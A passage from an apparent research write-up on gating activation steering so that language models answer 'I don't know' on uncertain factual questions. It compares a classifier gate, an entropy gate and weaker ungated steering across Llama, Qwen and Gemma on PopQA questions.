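A gate steers only the prompts that the classifier flags, so the other prompts have no off-target shift. The steering can use a different vector, which helps when the classifier's direction detects the concept well but steers poorly. LiSeCo and MERA already leave some hidden states unchanged, but their classifiers also help determine the change made to the others.

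Sadeghi and Becker tested a gate in their experiment on steering models toward "I don't know". They used 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and got one main answer and five random samples for each. If none of the six answers was correct and the main answer was wrong, they called the main answer an uncertain error when at most two samples repeated it and a confident error when at least four did. The steering vector was the mean hidden state for questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the mean for questions with at least one correct answer.

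The gate applied steering only to questions whose classifier score, computed before the model began to answer, was above the 90th percentile of scores for correctly answered questions. For comparison, another gate used the entropy of the first answer token, which measures the model's uncertainty about that token and requires no classifier. The table shows the increase in "I don't know" answers in percentage points. The last row shows the result of steering every question, but at a weaker strength that loses as many correct answers as the classifier gate does.

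| Steering | Original answers | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | Uncertain errors | 44.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 |
| Every question | Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Every question | Correct answers | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Classifier gate | Uncertain errors | 28.9 | 25.2 | 17.4 |
| Classifier gate | Correct answers | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Entropy gate | Uncertain errors | 40.0 | 22.8 | 18.0 |
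| Entropy gate | Correct answers | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Every question, more weakly | Uncertain errors | 24.9 | 12.2 | 15.0 |

Steering replaced many uncertain errors with "I don't know" but hardly affected confident ones, so it does little to reduce mistakes that a model makes consistently. The loss of correct answers looks smaller in percentages than in counts, because there were many more correct answers than uncertain errors. In Llama, steering every question removed about 80 uncertain errors but also 63 correct answers. With the classifier gate, steering removed about 52 uncertain errors and 21 correct answers.

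Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a successful gate must keep at least 80% of ungated steering's rise on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers. The classifier gate passed only in Qwen, where it kept 84% of the rise and lost 29% as many correct answers. In Llama it kept only 65% of the rise, and no other threshold they tried passed. In Gemma it kept 95% of the rise but lost four correct answers, which was too many because ungated steering lost only five and left little room for improvement.

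The entropy gate passed only in Llama, so neither gate was better overall. A classifier is therefore worth comparing with a simple uncertainty measure before relying on it as a gate. The results may also depend on how often these models already said "I don't know", which they did on 57% to 78% of the questions. Those answers made up most of the examples with no correct answer, so the steering vector mainly separated questions the models would decline from questions they could answer.

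The comparison with weaker steering is stronger evidence for gating than the pass-or-fail test is. For the same loss of correct answers, the classifier gate removed more uncertain errors than weaker steering did in all three models, by 4.0 percentage points in Llama, 13.0 in Qwen and 2.4 in Gemma.
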